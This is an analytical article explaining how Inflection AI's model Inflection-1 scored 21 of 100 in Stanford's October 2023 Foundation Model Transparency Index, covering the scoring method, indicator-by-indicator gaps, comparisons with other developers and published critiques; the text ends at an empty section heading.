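# How Inflection-1 Scored in Stanford's October 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index

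## What was Inflection-1, and how did the index arrive at 21 out of 100?

Inflection-1 is a large language model that Inflection AI, a startup in Palo Alto, California, announced on 22 June 2023. It powered Pi, the company's chatbot, released on 2 May, according to Reuters in *Hoffman and Suleyman's AI startup Inflection launches ChatGPT-like chatbot* (2023). Inflection drew more attention than most companies barely a year old. Fortune (2023) attributed this partly to the people behind it: Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, Reid Hoffman had co-founded LinkedIn, and the chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, was a former DeepMind researcher.

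The June announcement, Inflection AI's *Inflection-1* (2023), came with a seven-page technical memo of benchmark results. The headline result was 72.7% on MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, which put the model ahead of GPT-3.5 and the others in what Inflection called its compute class, meaning models trained with no more computation than Google's PaLM-540B. These results were for the raw model, whereas Pi ran on a version that Inflection had adapted further by a process it described only as proprietary. The company promised details of its safety methods in later memos. It also promised an API, which would let outside software query the model, but had not yet made it available to outsiders in mid-September 2023.

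In October 2023, the first Foundation Model Transparency Index (the 2023 index) gave Inflection 21 points out of 100, ranking it ninth among ten AI developers. Inflection-1 is a foundation model, which is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. The index came out of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, where Rishi Bommasani and the center's director, Percy Liang, assembled a team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton.

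*Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford HAI, 2023) reports the team's complaint that companies in the field were telling the public less and less. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) compares this with social media, where companies didn't disclose how they moderated content and shared user data, and harm followed. Without disclosure, Bommasani told Stanford HAI, "regulators can't even pose the right questions". The team hoped that a public ranking would push companies to copy their competitors' better practices, and that lawmakers would use it to decide which disclosures to require.

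### How the scoring worked

The team first drew up 100 indicators from the research literature and from public arguments about AI and other digital technologies. Nearly all are yes-or-no questions about whether the developer has disclosed a particular fact; a few are about whether outsiders can access the model or its data. Thirty-two are upstream, covering the data, the people who labelled it and the computing power used to build the model. Thirty-three concern the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks, and who outside the company can test it. The remaining 35 are downstream and cover how the model reaches people and what happens afterwards, including usage policies, the handling of user data and the number of people affected.

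Bommasani and his co-authors then chose which companies to score. They wanted influential developers that differed in their business and in how openly they released their models. They also wanted established companies that they could score again in later years, though Inflection was no longer in the index by the next edition.

The index scored each developer on one flagship model, the one the researchers judged most prominent or most capable based on the company's own descriptions. The choice took some judgment for OpenAI, which had more than a dozen models, but very little for Inflection, because Inflection-1 was the model the company had announced and the one that ran its product. For the downstream questions, the researchers looked at the main channel through which each model reached users, which for Inflection was Pi, its consumer chatbot. The 21 points therefore cover both what Inflection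 had published about the model itself and the terms, policies and notices for Pi.

The researchers accepted only information that the developer itself had made public by 15 September 2023. They searched each company's website and ran a set of reproducible Google searches. If they found nothing on an indicator, they counted the company as not transparent about it. Bommasani and colleagues concede that clients and governments may well have known more. A zero therefore means that they found no adequate public statement, and it is not evidence that Inflection had failed to do the thing in question.

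Two researchers independently scored every developer on every indicator. Each gave a 0 or a 1, named the source (usually a web page or two) and wrote a short justification. Across ten developers and 100 indicators, they agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 pairs of scores.

That percentage flatters the process a little, because two people who both answer "no" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this:

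κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the scorers agreed no more often than chance would produce, and a kappa of 1 means that they always agreed. The 2023 index had a kappa of 0.67. The two published figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement about 55% of the time, and that the scorers got roughly two-thirds of the way from there to perfect agreement. A conventional scale from the 1970s classes this as "substantial". It is respectable for a task that involves reading corporate documents, though the two scorers still disagreed at first on 148 of the 1,000 pairs, usually because one had overlooked a document or they had interpreted an indicator differently. They settled each case by discussion. Because kappa measures only agreement in the first round, it is not a margin of error on the final 21, and it does not show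 whether the 100 questions were the right ones.

To earn a point on an indicator, a developer had to state the information in its documentation or point explicitly to a document that did. Vague statements earned nothing. Inflection wrote in its announcement that the model was trained on "a very large dataset", for example, and got no point for data size. An explicit denial generally did earn the point, so a company that wrote that it had no way for users to give feedback would have scored on the feedback indicator. According to Stanford HAI, a company could also score on some indicators by explaining why it would not disclose the information.

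This rule makes a long run of zeros harder to excuse, since a plain sentence would have fixed some of them. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that it also creates a loophole, because a developer could climb the ranking by publishing a page of reasoned refusals while disclosing little. In 2023 this was only a theoretical concern, because companies almost never said what they did not do.

Developers earn points for disclosing information, regardless of how good or bad the disclosed practices are. A company that disclosed paying its data workers one cent an hour would get the point for wages, but a company that paid $20 an hour without disclosing it would not. The scorers usually rounded up when a disclosure seemed worth half a point, and they gave developers the benefit of the doubt in grey areas. By the index's own standard, 21 is therefore more likely to be a little too high than too low.

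Before publishing, the team sent each company its 100 provisional scores, with sources and justifications, and gave it two business weeks to submit rebuttals. These had to rely on information that was already public on 15 September, so no company could raise its score by publishing something new. All ten companies replied, and eight, including Inflection, contested particular scores.

The final score is the sum of the indicators, which all have equal weight. Disclosing what kind of input a model takes, which all ten developers did, therefore counts as much as disclosing the sources of all the training data, which only Hugging Face did. Readers who think training data matters more than terms of service can give it more weight, which would lower Inflection's score.

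### The ranking, and where the 21 points came from

| Rank | Developer (flagship model) | Upstream (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Downstream (of 35) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meta (Llama 2) | 14 | 22 | 18 | 54 |
| 2 | Hugging Face (BLOOMZ) | 21 | 16 | 16 | 53 |
| 3 | OpenAI (GPT-4) | 7 | 20 | 21 | 48 |
| 4 | Stability AI (Stable Diffusion 2) | 16 | 13 | 18 | 47 |
| 5 | Google (PaLM 2) | 6 | 15 | 19 | 40 |
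| 6 | Anthropic (Claude 2) | 5 | 15 | 16 | 36 |
| 7 | Cohere (Command) | 3 | 16 | 15 | 34 |
| 8 | AI21 Labs (Jurassic-2) | 0 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| 9 | **Inflection (Inflection-1)** | **0** | **7** | **14** | **21** |
| 10 | Amazon (Titan Text) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| | Mean | 7.2 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 37 |

All ten developers scored low. The highest score was 54 and the mean was 37, which put Inflection 16 points below the mean. Higher scores were achievable, since at least one developer got the point on 82 of the 100 indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the mean was still only 41 in the December 2025 edition, which used changed indicators.

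The paper also gives a figure of 20% for Inflection, separate from its overall score of 21, in a table that breaks the results down by topic. The 100 indicators fall into 23 topical groups, and the table shows the percentage of points each developer earned in 13 of the larger ones. For example, Inflection earned 50% for basic facts about the model, 60% for usage policy, and 0% for data. The 20%, in the bottom row, is the average of Inflection's 13 percentages.

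The figure to quote for Inflection is its total score of 21 out of 100, not that 20% average. The average gives a group of three indicators the same weight as a group of ten. It also leaves out the ten groups that the table does not show, which hold 24 indicators and 7 of Inflection's 21 points. AI21 Labs also averages 20% in the table, although its total score was four points higher.

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) republished the study in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, with the same totals, ranking, agreement rate and row of averages as in October 2023. They added a caveat that companies with bigger legal teams, or more staff to write documentation, are likely to score better, because that work earns points on many indicators. This is a fair point in favour of Inflection, a startup compared with Google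 and Meta, but it is weak on its own, because Amazon, also a large company, came last.

The split by domain says more about Inflection than the total does. Two-thirds of its points, 14 of 21, are downstream, where it was less than two points below the mean and level with AI21 Labs. The downstream domain also accounts for eight of the nine points by which it beat Amazon. On the model itself it earned 7 of 33, half the average. (That happens to be 21% as well, which is a coincidence.)

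EleutherAI, a research group known for releasing open models, objected that the index really measures how well a company has documented a commercial product. Inflection's result gives the objection some support, since the paperwork around Pi earned most of the points. But if this is a distortion, it helped Inflection, which would have scored 7 out of 65 without the 35 downstream indicators.

All seven of those points concern the finished model. Inflection scored zero on the 32 upstream indicators, which cover what went into building it. Companies that don't release their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) averaged 9% on these indicators, and AI21 Labs and Amazon also scored zero.

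## What did Inflection leave out about how the model was built and tested?

Most of what Inflection had published about Inflection-1 was in its seven-page technical memo, which is nearly all benchmark results. Inflection tested the model on 14 public benchmarks covering exams, trivia, common sense, reading, mathematics and coding. Inflection-1 scored 72.7% on MMLU, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4. It also solved 62.9% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5. It did worse than GPT-3.5 at coding, solving 35.4% of the problems in HumanEval to GPT-3.5's 48.1%. Inflection acknowledged this weakness and said it had done no work on coding because its products didn't need it.

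Inflection described how it built the model in only a few lines. It wrote that it had used "a large dataset" and "thousands of NVIDIA H100 GPUs", which are chips for training and running AI models. It called the architecture, dataset and training procedure proprietary and left out their details. It said it had built safety into Pi at a later stage, and left that subject for the promised follow-up memo.

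Inflection's results may well be right, but these omissions make them harder to check. A model can do well on a benchmark partly because it saw the questions during training, and outsiders can't rule that out without knowing what was in the dataset. Inflection pointed out that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on part of the training sets for two mathematics benchmarks, but it didn't say whether Inflection-1 had seen them too. Inflection's claim that its model was the best in its compute class also rests partly on a guess, because it assigned GPT-3.5 to that class even though OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-3.5 took.

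### The 32 upstream zeros

Inflection received no points for calling the details proprietary. Developers could also earn points by explicitly stating that they had not done something, but Inflection didn't qualify because it had declined to say what it did. The table lists the six upstream groups alongside what the company had written in its memo and announcement.

| Upstream group | Indicators | Highest score by any developer | In Inflection's memo and announcement |
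|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | 6 (Hugging Face) | "A very large dataset" |
| Data labor | 7 | 6 (Hugging Face) | Nothing about workers; a claim to do everything in-house |
| Data access | 2 | 2 (Hugging Face, Stability AI) | Nothing |
| Compute | 7 | 4 (Meta, Stability AI) | "Thousands" of H100 chips; an upper limit on computation |
| Methods | 4 | 4 (Hugging Face, Stability AI) | Pre-training, then a proprietary adaptation for Pi |
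| Privacy and copyright mitigations | 2 | 2 (Hugging Face) | Nothing |

Six of these zeros don't distinguish Inflection from its competitors, because no company scored on those indicators, which include who created the training data, its copyright status, and exactly how much computation the training took. At least one competitor earned the point on each of the other 26. Private model weights don't explain all 26 zeros, since OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere also kept their weights private and still earned between three and seven upstream points each.

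Some of the data indicators were fairly easy to satisfy. Six developers, including OpenAI, got a point for describing how they had cleaned or organised their data. Others were harder, such as the one on data sources, which required a developer to name the websites, databases or suppliers it had used. Bommasani and colleagues decided in advance that saying the data came from the internet would not be enough.

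The data labor group covers the people who write, label or check training data, including their employers, locations, pay, instructions and protections. Inflection wrote that the version of the model in Pi had undergone "alignment with human preferences". People presumably supplied those preferences, but the memo contains nothing about who they were. No developer except Hugging Face, whose model drew on volunteers, earned more than two of the group's seven points.

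The two data access points went to developers that let outsiders search or download the training data, not just read a description of it. Only Hugging Face and Stability AI did. The last group covers what a developer did about personal information and copyrighted material in its data. Four developers scored on privacy, and a developer could have scored just by saying it had taken no steps.

### Were any of the upstream zeros contestable?

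The paper behind the index doesn't discuss each of Inflection's zeros, so the reasons suggested here are inferences from the published definitions. Readers can check them against the team's public repository, which holds a written justification for each score, according to *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*, AI as Normal Technology's newsletter post announcing the index.

The clearest example is the hardware indicator, which required developers to disclose the type and number of chips used to build the model, with the number accurate to one significant figure. Bommasani and colleagues gave "800 NVIDIA H100 GPUs" as an example of a good answer. Inflection's memo named the type but gave the number only as "thousands", which could mean 2,000 or 9,000, so the score of zero is correct based on the memo alone.

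Five days after the memo, however, Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023) gave a more precise number. It describes a cluster of "over 3,500" H100s that had just set a speed record on MLPerf, an industry benchmark for AI hardware. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, put the exact number at 3,584. Either figure is precise enough for the indicator.

A developer gets no point under the definition if it discloses the hardware it generally uses but not the hardware it used for the model in question. Inflection described its cluster as it stood on 27 June, when the cluster was still growing and Inflection-1 was already finished. The post mentions the model but doesn't state that Inflection trained it on those 3,500 chips. NVIDIA wrote that Inflection had "harnessed that performance" to build its model, but the index didn't count statements by other companies.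 The score of zero is therefore justified, although one more sentence from Inflection giving the approximate number of chips used for this model would have earned the point.

The same post is relevant to a separate indicator, hardware ownership, on which five developers scored. Inflection called the hardware "the Inflection AI cluster", while NVIDIA said Inflection had co-developed it and CoreWeave, a cloud company, operated it. Neither description establishes who owned the chips or whether they were used to train Inflection-1. A generous scorer might still have given the point. EleutherAI, whose authors had links to the project behind Hugging Face's BLOOMZ, complained that scorers had wrongly given BLOOMZ a zero on this indicator, since the information was in a paper linked from its documentation.

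Inflection also gave an upper limit for the computation it had used, by placing the model in the class trained with no more computation than Google's PaLM-540B, which used roughly ten times as much as GPT-3. This was more than some competitors disclosed, but the indicator required a figure, and a model trained with a fifth of PaLM's computation would also belong in that class. Bommasani and colleagues noted that several developers had published enough for outsiders to work out an estimate or upper bound, and none of them got the point, so the scoring was at least consistent.

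Inflection had a better argument on third-party partners. A developer could earn this point by reporting that it was the only organisation involved in developing the model. Inflection AI came close in its June announcement, which said "we do everything in-house for AI training and inference", from taking in data to designing the model and running the infrastructure. But five days later, the company wrote that it had worked with NVIDIA and CoreWeave to optimise the cluster. Those two names might have earned the point as a list of partners if Inflection had tied them to the making of Inflection-1. Because one statement implied no partners and the other named two, I would not expect a scorer to award the point.

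Inflection could also arguably have received the point for model objectives. A developer only had to state the purpose of each training stage it described, and Inflection had described an adaptation stage meant to align the model with human preferences and a safety policy. OpenAI got this point for GPT-4, and EleutherAI objected that OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about its methods. But Inflection gave no objective for the main pre-training stage, and it had called the whole procedure proprietary. Even with the points for partners, objectives and hardware ownership, it would have had 3 upstream points out of 32, the same as Cohere.

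### The model itself: seven points out of 33

Inflection earned three of its seven model points for basic disclosures: the model's input type, its output type (both text), and a central document with key information about it. Two more were for describing and evaluating the model's capabilities, which the benchmark results covered. The last two were for describing the model's limitations, where the admission about coding probably helped, and for describing mitigations, or steps to reduce its risks.

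Inflection didn't disclose the model's size, but neither did seven of the other nine developers. It also didn't disclose the architecture, though five other developers scored points for doing so. The memo opens with a remark about language models based on the Transformer, the standard design, but doesn't describe how Inflection-1 itself works.

The larger gap is in risk, where Inflection scored zero on all seven indicators. These cover describing and demonstrating risks, testing for unintentional harms such as bias, testing for deliberate misuse such as fraud, making both kinds of test reproducible, and having outsiders evaluate the risks. Amazon and Hugging Face, which came second in the whole index, also scored zero on all seven. No developer got the point for testing for deliberate misuse.

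Unlike Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, Inflection also published no test of whether its mitigations worked. This matters more because the memo has no results, on safety or anything else, for the version people talked to in Pi. Its results were for the raw model, and Inflection wrote that adapting that model for Pi had enhanced some capabilities and suppressed others. Inflection may have tested the Pi version thoroughly in private, but we can't tell from the zeros.

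Inflection did not score on trustworthiness, which includes how reliable a model is and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Only OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs did. Inflection also missed both points for disclosing the time and computation the model needs to produce an answer, though only Meta and Hugging Face earned at least one of those.

Inflection got no point for making its capability evaluations reproducible, and that zero looks harder to defend than any of its zeros in the upstream domain. The indicator's definition counts evaluations on standard benchmarks as sufficiently reproducible. Inflection used standard benchmarks, reported how many worked examples it gave the model on each, and linked to the exact prompts for one of them. Google and Anthropic both got the point. The scorers may have reasoned that nobody outside Inflection could run the tests on a model they couldn't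 query. That concern is sensible, but the definition is about whether the test data and procedure are available, and separate indicators cover access to the model.

### Did talking to Pi count as access to Inflection-1?

Inflection-1 was the only one of the ten models that didn't get the point for black-box access, which means being able to send a model inputs and receive outputs without seeing its internals. Bommasani and colleagues classed it as fully closed, though anyone could open Pi and start a conversation. They noted that Inflection planned to offer an API.

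The indicator's question is "Is black box model access provided to external entities?", and the definition accepts any reasonable level of access, including "an interface to query the model". Inflection has a good case under this wording, because a chat window is an interface. The paper's scale of release strategies includes a level for models that people reach through a website or app, and the paper cites Midjourney, an image generator available through the chat platform Discord, as an example of black-box access without an API. It reserves "fully closed" for cases such as models used only inside a company, so the label fits poorly for a model behind a public chatbot.

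The case for the zero depends on what "the model" refers to. Inflection distinguished Inflection-1 from the adapted variant in Pi. Someone who got a strange answer from Pi couldn't tell whether it came from the underlying model, the adaptation, or other processing in the product. A chat window is also an impractical way to run thousands of benchmark questions. EleutherAI argued that the index confuses models with the services built on them. That criticism supports the zero, perhaps unintentionally, because under a strict separation, access to Pi would not count as access to Inflection-1.

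Amazon got the point even though, as Fortune (2023) reported, its Titan Text was still in private preview. The definition allows a developer to limit who has access, as long as the limits are transparent. The scorers seem to have cared whether customers could query the model itself, even if only a small group could. Wide public use of an adapted version did not count.

The distinction is defensible, but the index didn't apply it throughout. In the downstream domain, the researchers gave Inflection 14 points by treating Pi as the way Inflection-1 reached the public. The mitigations point probably also depended on Pi, where Inflection had added its safety measures. If the scorers had treated Pi and Inflection-1 as the same model everywhere, Inflection would have gained points on access, but its point for evaluating capabilities would have been in doubt, because the benchmarks covered only the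 raw model. If they had separated the two everywhere, Inflection would have lost far more points, so the index's mixed approach favored Inflection on balance.

The decision probably lost Inflection two points rather than one. Inflection was also the only developer that did not get the point for allowing third parties to evaluate the model's limitations. A developer could earn that point just by having an API and not forbidding such tests. With both points, Inflection would have scored 23 and still come ninth.

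### Why AI21 Labs scored four points more

AI21 Labs ranked one place above Inflection. The two companies tied in the upstream and downstream domains, but in the model domain AI21 earned 11 points for its model Jurassic-2 and Inflection earned 7. They had only three of these points in common: input type, output type and a description of capabilities. The table shows the 12 indicators on which they differed.

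| Model indicator | Inflection-1 | Jurassic-2 | Did the point depend on outside access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central documentation | 1 | 0 | No |
| Evaluation of capabilities | 1 | 0 | No |
| Description of limitations | 1 | 0 | No |
| Description of mitigations | 1 | 0 | No |
| Demonstration of capabilities | 0 | 1 | No |
| Description of risks | 0 | 1 | No |
| Black-box access | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Third parties able to evaluate limitations | 0 | 1 | Yes |
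| Third-party evaluation of capabilities | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Third-party evaluation of risks | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Evaluation of trustworthiness | 0 | 1 | Yes, in AI21's case |
| Reproducible evaluation of trustworthiness | 0 | 1 | Yes, in AI21's case |

AI21 had an API, so outsiders could test its model. One project that did this kind of testing was HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, which puts many companies' models through the same set of tests. Bommasani and colleagues credit AI21's reproducible trustworthiness evaluation to its use of HELM. The third-party evaluations of capabilities and risks probably came from the same place, though the paper doesn't confirm it. (HELM comes from the same Stanford center as the index, so AI21 gained points from work by the index's own colleagues. Cohere did too.)

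Six of AI21's eight extra points therefore seem to come from outsiders being able to query its model through an API, which Inflection lacked. Without those six, AI21 would have had 5 model points to Inflection's 7, and the two companies would have swapped places.

Not having an API doesn't excuse all of Inflection's omissions. An API alone didn't secure the six points, since Amazon had one and earned only two of them. To score on third-party evaluations, a developer had to refer to public results in its own materials, as AI21 did. Inflection could also have published its own trustworthiness tests, which is how OpenAI scored in that area, or given selected researchers private access before its API was ready. AI21's other two points, for showing examples of what its model could do and for describing its risks, required only a few pages of writing.

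Inflection scored higher than AI21 for reporting its own tests but lower for letting outsiders run theirs. The index gives a point for each, but outside testing would be more useful to someone deciding whether to believe a company's benchmark results.

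## What did Inflection disclose about how Pi was used, and what was still missing?

Inflection earned 14 of its 21 points in the downstream domain, mostly for what it told people about Pi. The company suggested using the chatbot as a "coach, confidante, creative partner or sounding board" in its launch post, *An Inflection point*. In *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*, Konrad described Mustafa Suleyman telling Pi about a gym injury and his worries over a presentation. People tell a confidante private things, so it mattered what Inflection did with their conversations and how it treated users who broke its rules.

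Bommasani and colleagues included the downstream domain because AI affects society most directly through its use, though earlier work on AI transparency had focused on data and models. The table compares Inflection's points with the average for all ten developers.

| Downstream group | Indicators | Inflection | Mean of ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | 7 | 3 | 4.1 |
| Usage policy | 5 | 3 | 2.2 |
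| Model behavior policy | 3 | 2 | 0.7 |
| User interface | 2 | 2 | 1.7 |
| User data protection | 3 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Model updates | 3 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Feedback | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Impact | 7 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Downstream documentation | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Total | 35 | 14 | 15.7 |

Five of the 14 points went to every developer, for naming the distribution channels, publishing terms of service, listing permitted and prohibited uses, explaining how the company stores and shares user data, and stating what it may use that data for. Three more went to almost every developer, for providing a feedback mechanism, disclaimers about using the model, and a notice that users are talking to an AI system.

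Inflection was one of six developers that disclosed which of their own products used their model. The title of its June announcement, "Inflection-1: Pi's Best-in-Class LLM", named the product. Inflection was also one of five developers that described a mechanism for monitoring use.

The remaining four points, which few other companies earned, all concern policies. A usage policy sets out what people may do with a model, while a behavior policy sets out what the model may produce. Only Inflection and OpenAI disclosed a way to appeal a penalty for breaking the usage policy, and only Inflection and Google scored for justifying such penalties. Only Inflection, OpenAI and Anthropic published rules for the model's behavior, and only Inflection and Stability AI explained how they might enforce such rules. Across the eight indicators on usage and behavior policies, where the mean score was 2.9, Inflection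 earned five points, level with Anthropic and one behind OpenAI.

### What Pi's policies contained in September 2023

Bommasani and colleagues list five main Inflection documents that they searched. Three are about the model: the technical memo, the June announcement and a sheet of sample exam questions. The other two, a policy page on Pi's website and a safety page on Inflection's, probably supplied most of the downstream points. The paper doesn't reproduce these pages, so readers have to infer their contents from the points and the definitions, or look up the archived copies that the scorers linked to in their justifications.

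To earn these points, Inflection must have disclosed at least two of three categories (permitted, restricted and prohibited) for uses of the model, and the same for the model's own behavior. It must also have made a reasonable attempt to describe how it monitored use, because the scorers gave no credit for saying only that it collected usage data.

The point for justifying penalties is harder to interpret, because a developer could earn it either by promising to tell users which rule they had broken or by stating that it would give no reasons. It therefore doesn't show that users banned from Pi got an explanation. The appeals point is firmer evidence, because the scorers gave it only if a mechanism existed. Few companies had one in their terms at the time. According to *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* (Bai, 2023), OpenAI added one to its terms only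 that November, so OpenAI's point presumably came from another page.

Inflection got no point for explaining how it enforced its usage policy, which seems odd given that it got points for appeals and justifications. A developer had to explain most of the enforcement process to earn the point, including how it spotted violations, what steps it took and how it carried them out. One line reserving the right to close accounts was not enough. Pi's users could apparently find out how to contest a ban, but not much about how Inflection would decide on one.

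Inflection AI's *Transparency & Content Moderation Policy* (2025) gives a fuller answer. It describes automated classifiers and human review of content that users flag, lists suspension and termination among the penalties, and names factors the company weighs, such as severity and repeat violations. It also gives an email address for appeals. This would probably have earned the enforcement point, although the policy doesn't promise to tell users why they have lost access. Inflection last updated the policy more than two years after the index's cutoff, so it isn't evidence of what users could read in 2023.

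Inflection could have lost one or both of its points for notices and disclaimers if the researchers had applied their definitions literally. The definitions cover every channel with a user interface, but the researchers decided not to count mobile apps after assessing some of them. They remarked that the mobile versions from Inflection and OpenAI didn't appear to meet the same standard. A later page, Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol*, commits the company to telling users in their first chat that Pi is an AI.

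The two points on user data are weak evidence about privacy, since a developer could earn one of them by reporting that it put no limits on its use of the data.

### The 21 missing points

The 21 points that Inflection missed include eight that no developer earned, which are serious gaps across the industry. Five of the eight concern impact: the number of people affected, the market sectors affected, usage by country, a report on usage, and any way for users to get redress for harm. The other three are a summary of user feedback, a summary of government inquiries, and a procedure for giving outsiders access to usage data.

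Some of the eight missing points would have been easy to earn. A company could earn the redress point by reporting that it had no redress mechanism, and the data access point by reporting that it shared no usage data with outsiders. EleutherAI complains that the indicator on government inquiries is unfair to developers that have never received one, since they score zero unless they say so. That complaint is reasonable in the case of Pi, which had been public for only four and a half months, though it makes no difference to the ranking.

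At least one competitor earned each of the other 13.

| Downstream point that Inflection missed | Developers that earned it |
|---|---|
| How the company released the model | 8 |
| Central documentation for downstream users | 8 |
| Versioning protocol | 7 |
| Change log | 7 |
| Documentation for responsible downstream use | 6 |
| Deprecation policy (what happens when a model is retired) | 5 |
| Model license | 5 |
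| Who may and may not use the model | 5 |
| How the company enforces its usage policy | 3 |
| Number of applications that depend on the model | 3 |
| How the usage and behavior policies work together | 2 |
| Detection of machine-generated content | 1 |
| How the company decides whether to release a model | 1 |

Inflection shared each of these gaps with at least one other developer. For example, Cohere also had no point for its release process, and Amazon had none for documentation. But most developers earned the first five points, so Inflection fell behind most clearly on those.

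Three of the 13 concern model updates. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that Inflection and Amazon scored zero on all three partly because their models were at an earlier stage of release than some others. This is plausible for the change log, because a company that has just released its first model may have no changes to record. It is less convincing for the other two, because a company can decide how to number and retire its models before it has a second one. The name Inflection-1 also suggests that Inflection already expected to make more. Without a versioning protocol, someone who noticed that Pi had started answering differently couldn't check whether Inflection had changed the model.

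Inflection's lack of an API helps explain the missing license and documentation. Outside developers couldn't build on Inflection-1, so Inflection had little reason to write instructions for them. But it could have earned the point on responsible use by stating that it provided no such documentation. It could also have tried for the point on applications by stating how many there were, possibly just one, since it had no API. The three developers that earned this point, Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI, did so because Hugging Face's platform shows which apps hosted there use their models. The researchers admit that this is a poor estimate of the total and that they scored it generously.

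The zero for disclosing who may use the model is more troubling because Inflection offered Pi as a confidante. A later version of Inflection AI's *Terms of Service* bars anyone under 18. The 2023 score shows only that the scorers found no clear description of who could and couldn't use the model, so Pi may still have had an age limit then.

I would put less weight on the zero for detecting machine-generated text. EleutherAI points out that nobody knew of a reliable method for text, and that OpenAI had withdrawn its own detector after admitting it didn't work. Stability AI, the only developer to score, makes an image generator. Only Hugging Face explained how it made its release decision. Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety (Inflection)* (2023) came out on 30 October, too late to count.

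### Does the index measure products instead of models?

EleutherAI bases its objection about product documentation on a distinction between models and hosted services. It regards a model as a research artifact that people create once, describe in a paper and release under a license, whereas a service has accounts, moderation and terms of service. It says the questions about permitted users, appeals and AI notices, for example, make sense only for a service. People download BLOOMZ and run it themselves, so there are no accounts to suspend.

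EleutherAI counted more than ten questions that didn't apply to BLOOMZ, and its own rescoring raised the model's score from 53% to 85%. Lambert (2023), who wrote the critique *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* with three others, adds that transparency should mean "openness in good faith" and that the index defines it in a way that suits technology companies.

Twelve of Inflection's 14 downstream points concern running Pi as a service: terms, rules, notices, user data, feedback and monitoring. Those 12 points make up more than half of its total score.

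The ranking fits the criticism less well. Inflection came ninth, while the three developers with downloadable models, Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI, were all in the top four. If product paperwork had decided the results, Inflection should have done well and those three badly. Without the downstream domain, Inflection would still be ninth, those three would take the first three places, and OpenAI would fall from third to fourth.

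Open developers even did slightly better in the downstream domain, averaging 49% to the closed developers' 43%. AI as Normal Technology says closed developers would be expected to do much better on questions about downstream use, because a company that controls access to its model can answer them more easily. Without Amazon, the closed average rises to 47%. On the eight policy indicators, closed developers averaged 3.3 points and open developers averaged 2. EleutherAI is right that those questions favor companies running a service. The open developers made up the difference elsewhere, especially on model updates, where all three earned every point.

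In the 2025 edition, Bommasani and colleagues found that companies selling to other businesses were considerably more transparent than those with consumer products, averaging about five times as many points on upstream questions. This also suggests that a consumer product doesn't bring an easy advantage, though the comparison is loose because the indicators had changed and only two of the companies sold solely to consumers.

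EleutherAI argues that open models ranked higher despite a bias against them because the real gap in transparency is so large, which could well be true. The remaining disagreement is about what an index of foundation models should cover. Someone confiding in Pi would probably care more about the data policy than the number of chips, while a scientist checking Inflection's benchmark results would care far more about the training data.

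EleutherAI also quotes the index team's replies to some specific complaints. The team said that releasing a model's weights helps a developer on six indicators, covering access and updates. EleutherAI corrected an earlier version of its post that had overlooked the point awarded for full access, but noted that GPT-4 had earned the other five points without releasing its weights. Inflection earned none of the six. The team also said that a developer could earn points by disclosing that it didn't store or sell user data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to disclaim everything that someone might one day criticize them for.

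Lambert reports that Shayne Longpre, who co-wrote the index, acknowledged flaws in the method and said the team had preferred to do something about transparency despite them. This is a critic's account of a private conversation, though a friendly one. The team has since written in the Foundation Model Transparency Index repository that only its own scores are validated, which would exclude EleutherAI's 85%.

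EleutherAI also predicted that the index would become a "pay-to-win game", in which big companies hire people to write documentation and newcomers fall behind. Inflection, a newcomer, doesn't fit this prediction very well, since it matched Anthropic on usage and behavior policies.

Bommasani and colleagues warn in their list of limitations that companies can use disclosure to look responsible without changing what they do. This applies to Inflection's best results, because a published appeals route doesn't show that anyone read the appeals. They also acknowledge that yes-or-no scoring hides differences in detail, since a company that just met the standard for describing its monitoring got the same point as one that explained it thoroughly. They advise readers to use the index alongside other measures of how companies behave.

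## How did Inflection respond, and why is it missing from the 2024 index?

Inflection privately contested some of its scores before Bommasani and colleagues published the index, as did seven of the other nine companies. Google and AI21 Labs replied without contesting any. On average, each of the eight companies contested 8.75 scores and gained 1.25 points, or one point for every seven scores contested.

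The researchers had promised to keep the correspondence private, so outsiders don't know which scores Inflection disputed or whether it gained anything. The low success rate is weak evidence of who was right, because many of the challenges exposed misunderstandings about what an indicator meant, and the team often responded by tightening a definition or a justification without changing the score.

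The team also encouraged every company to publish a written response, but Inflection doesn't seem to have done so. In Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023), Amazon complained that Titan Text was being judged too early, before its general release. Meta declined to comment and OpenAI didn't reply. The article has no comment from Inflection, and no public statement by the company about the index has turned up elsewhere, including in its own announcements over the following months. Inflection could have made a similar complaint because its API wasn't out yet, but it would have been less convincing because its chatbot had been public since May.

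### The safety policy of 30 October 2023

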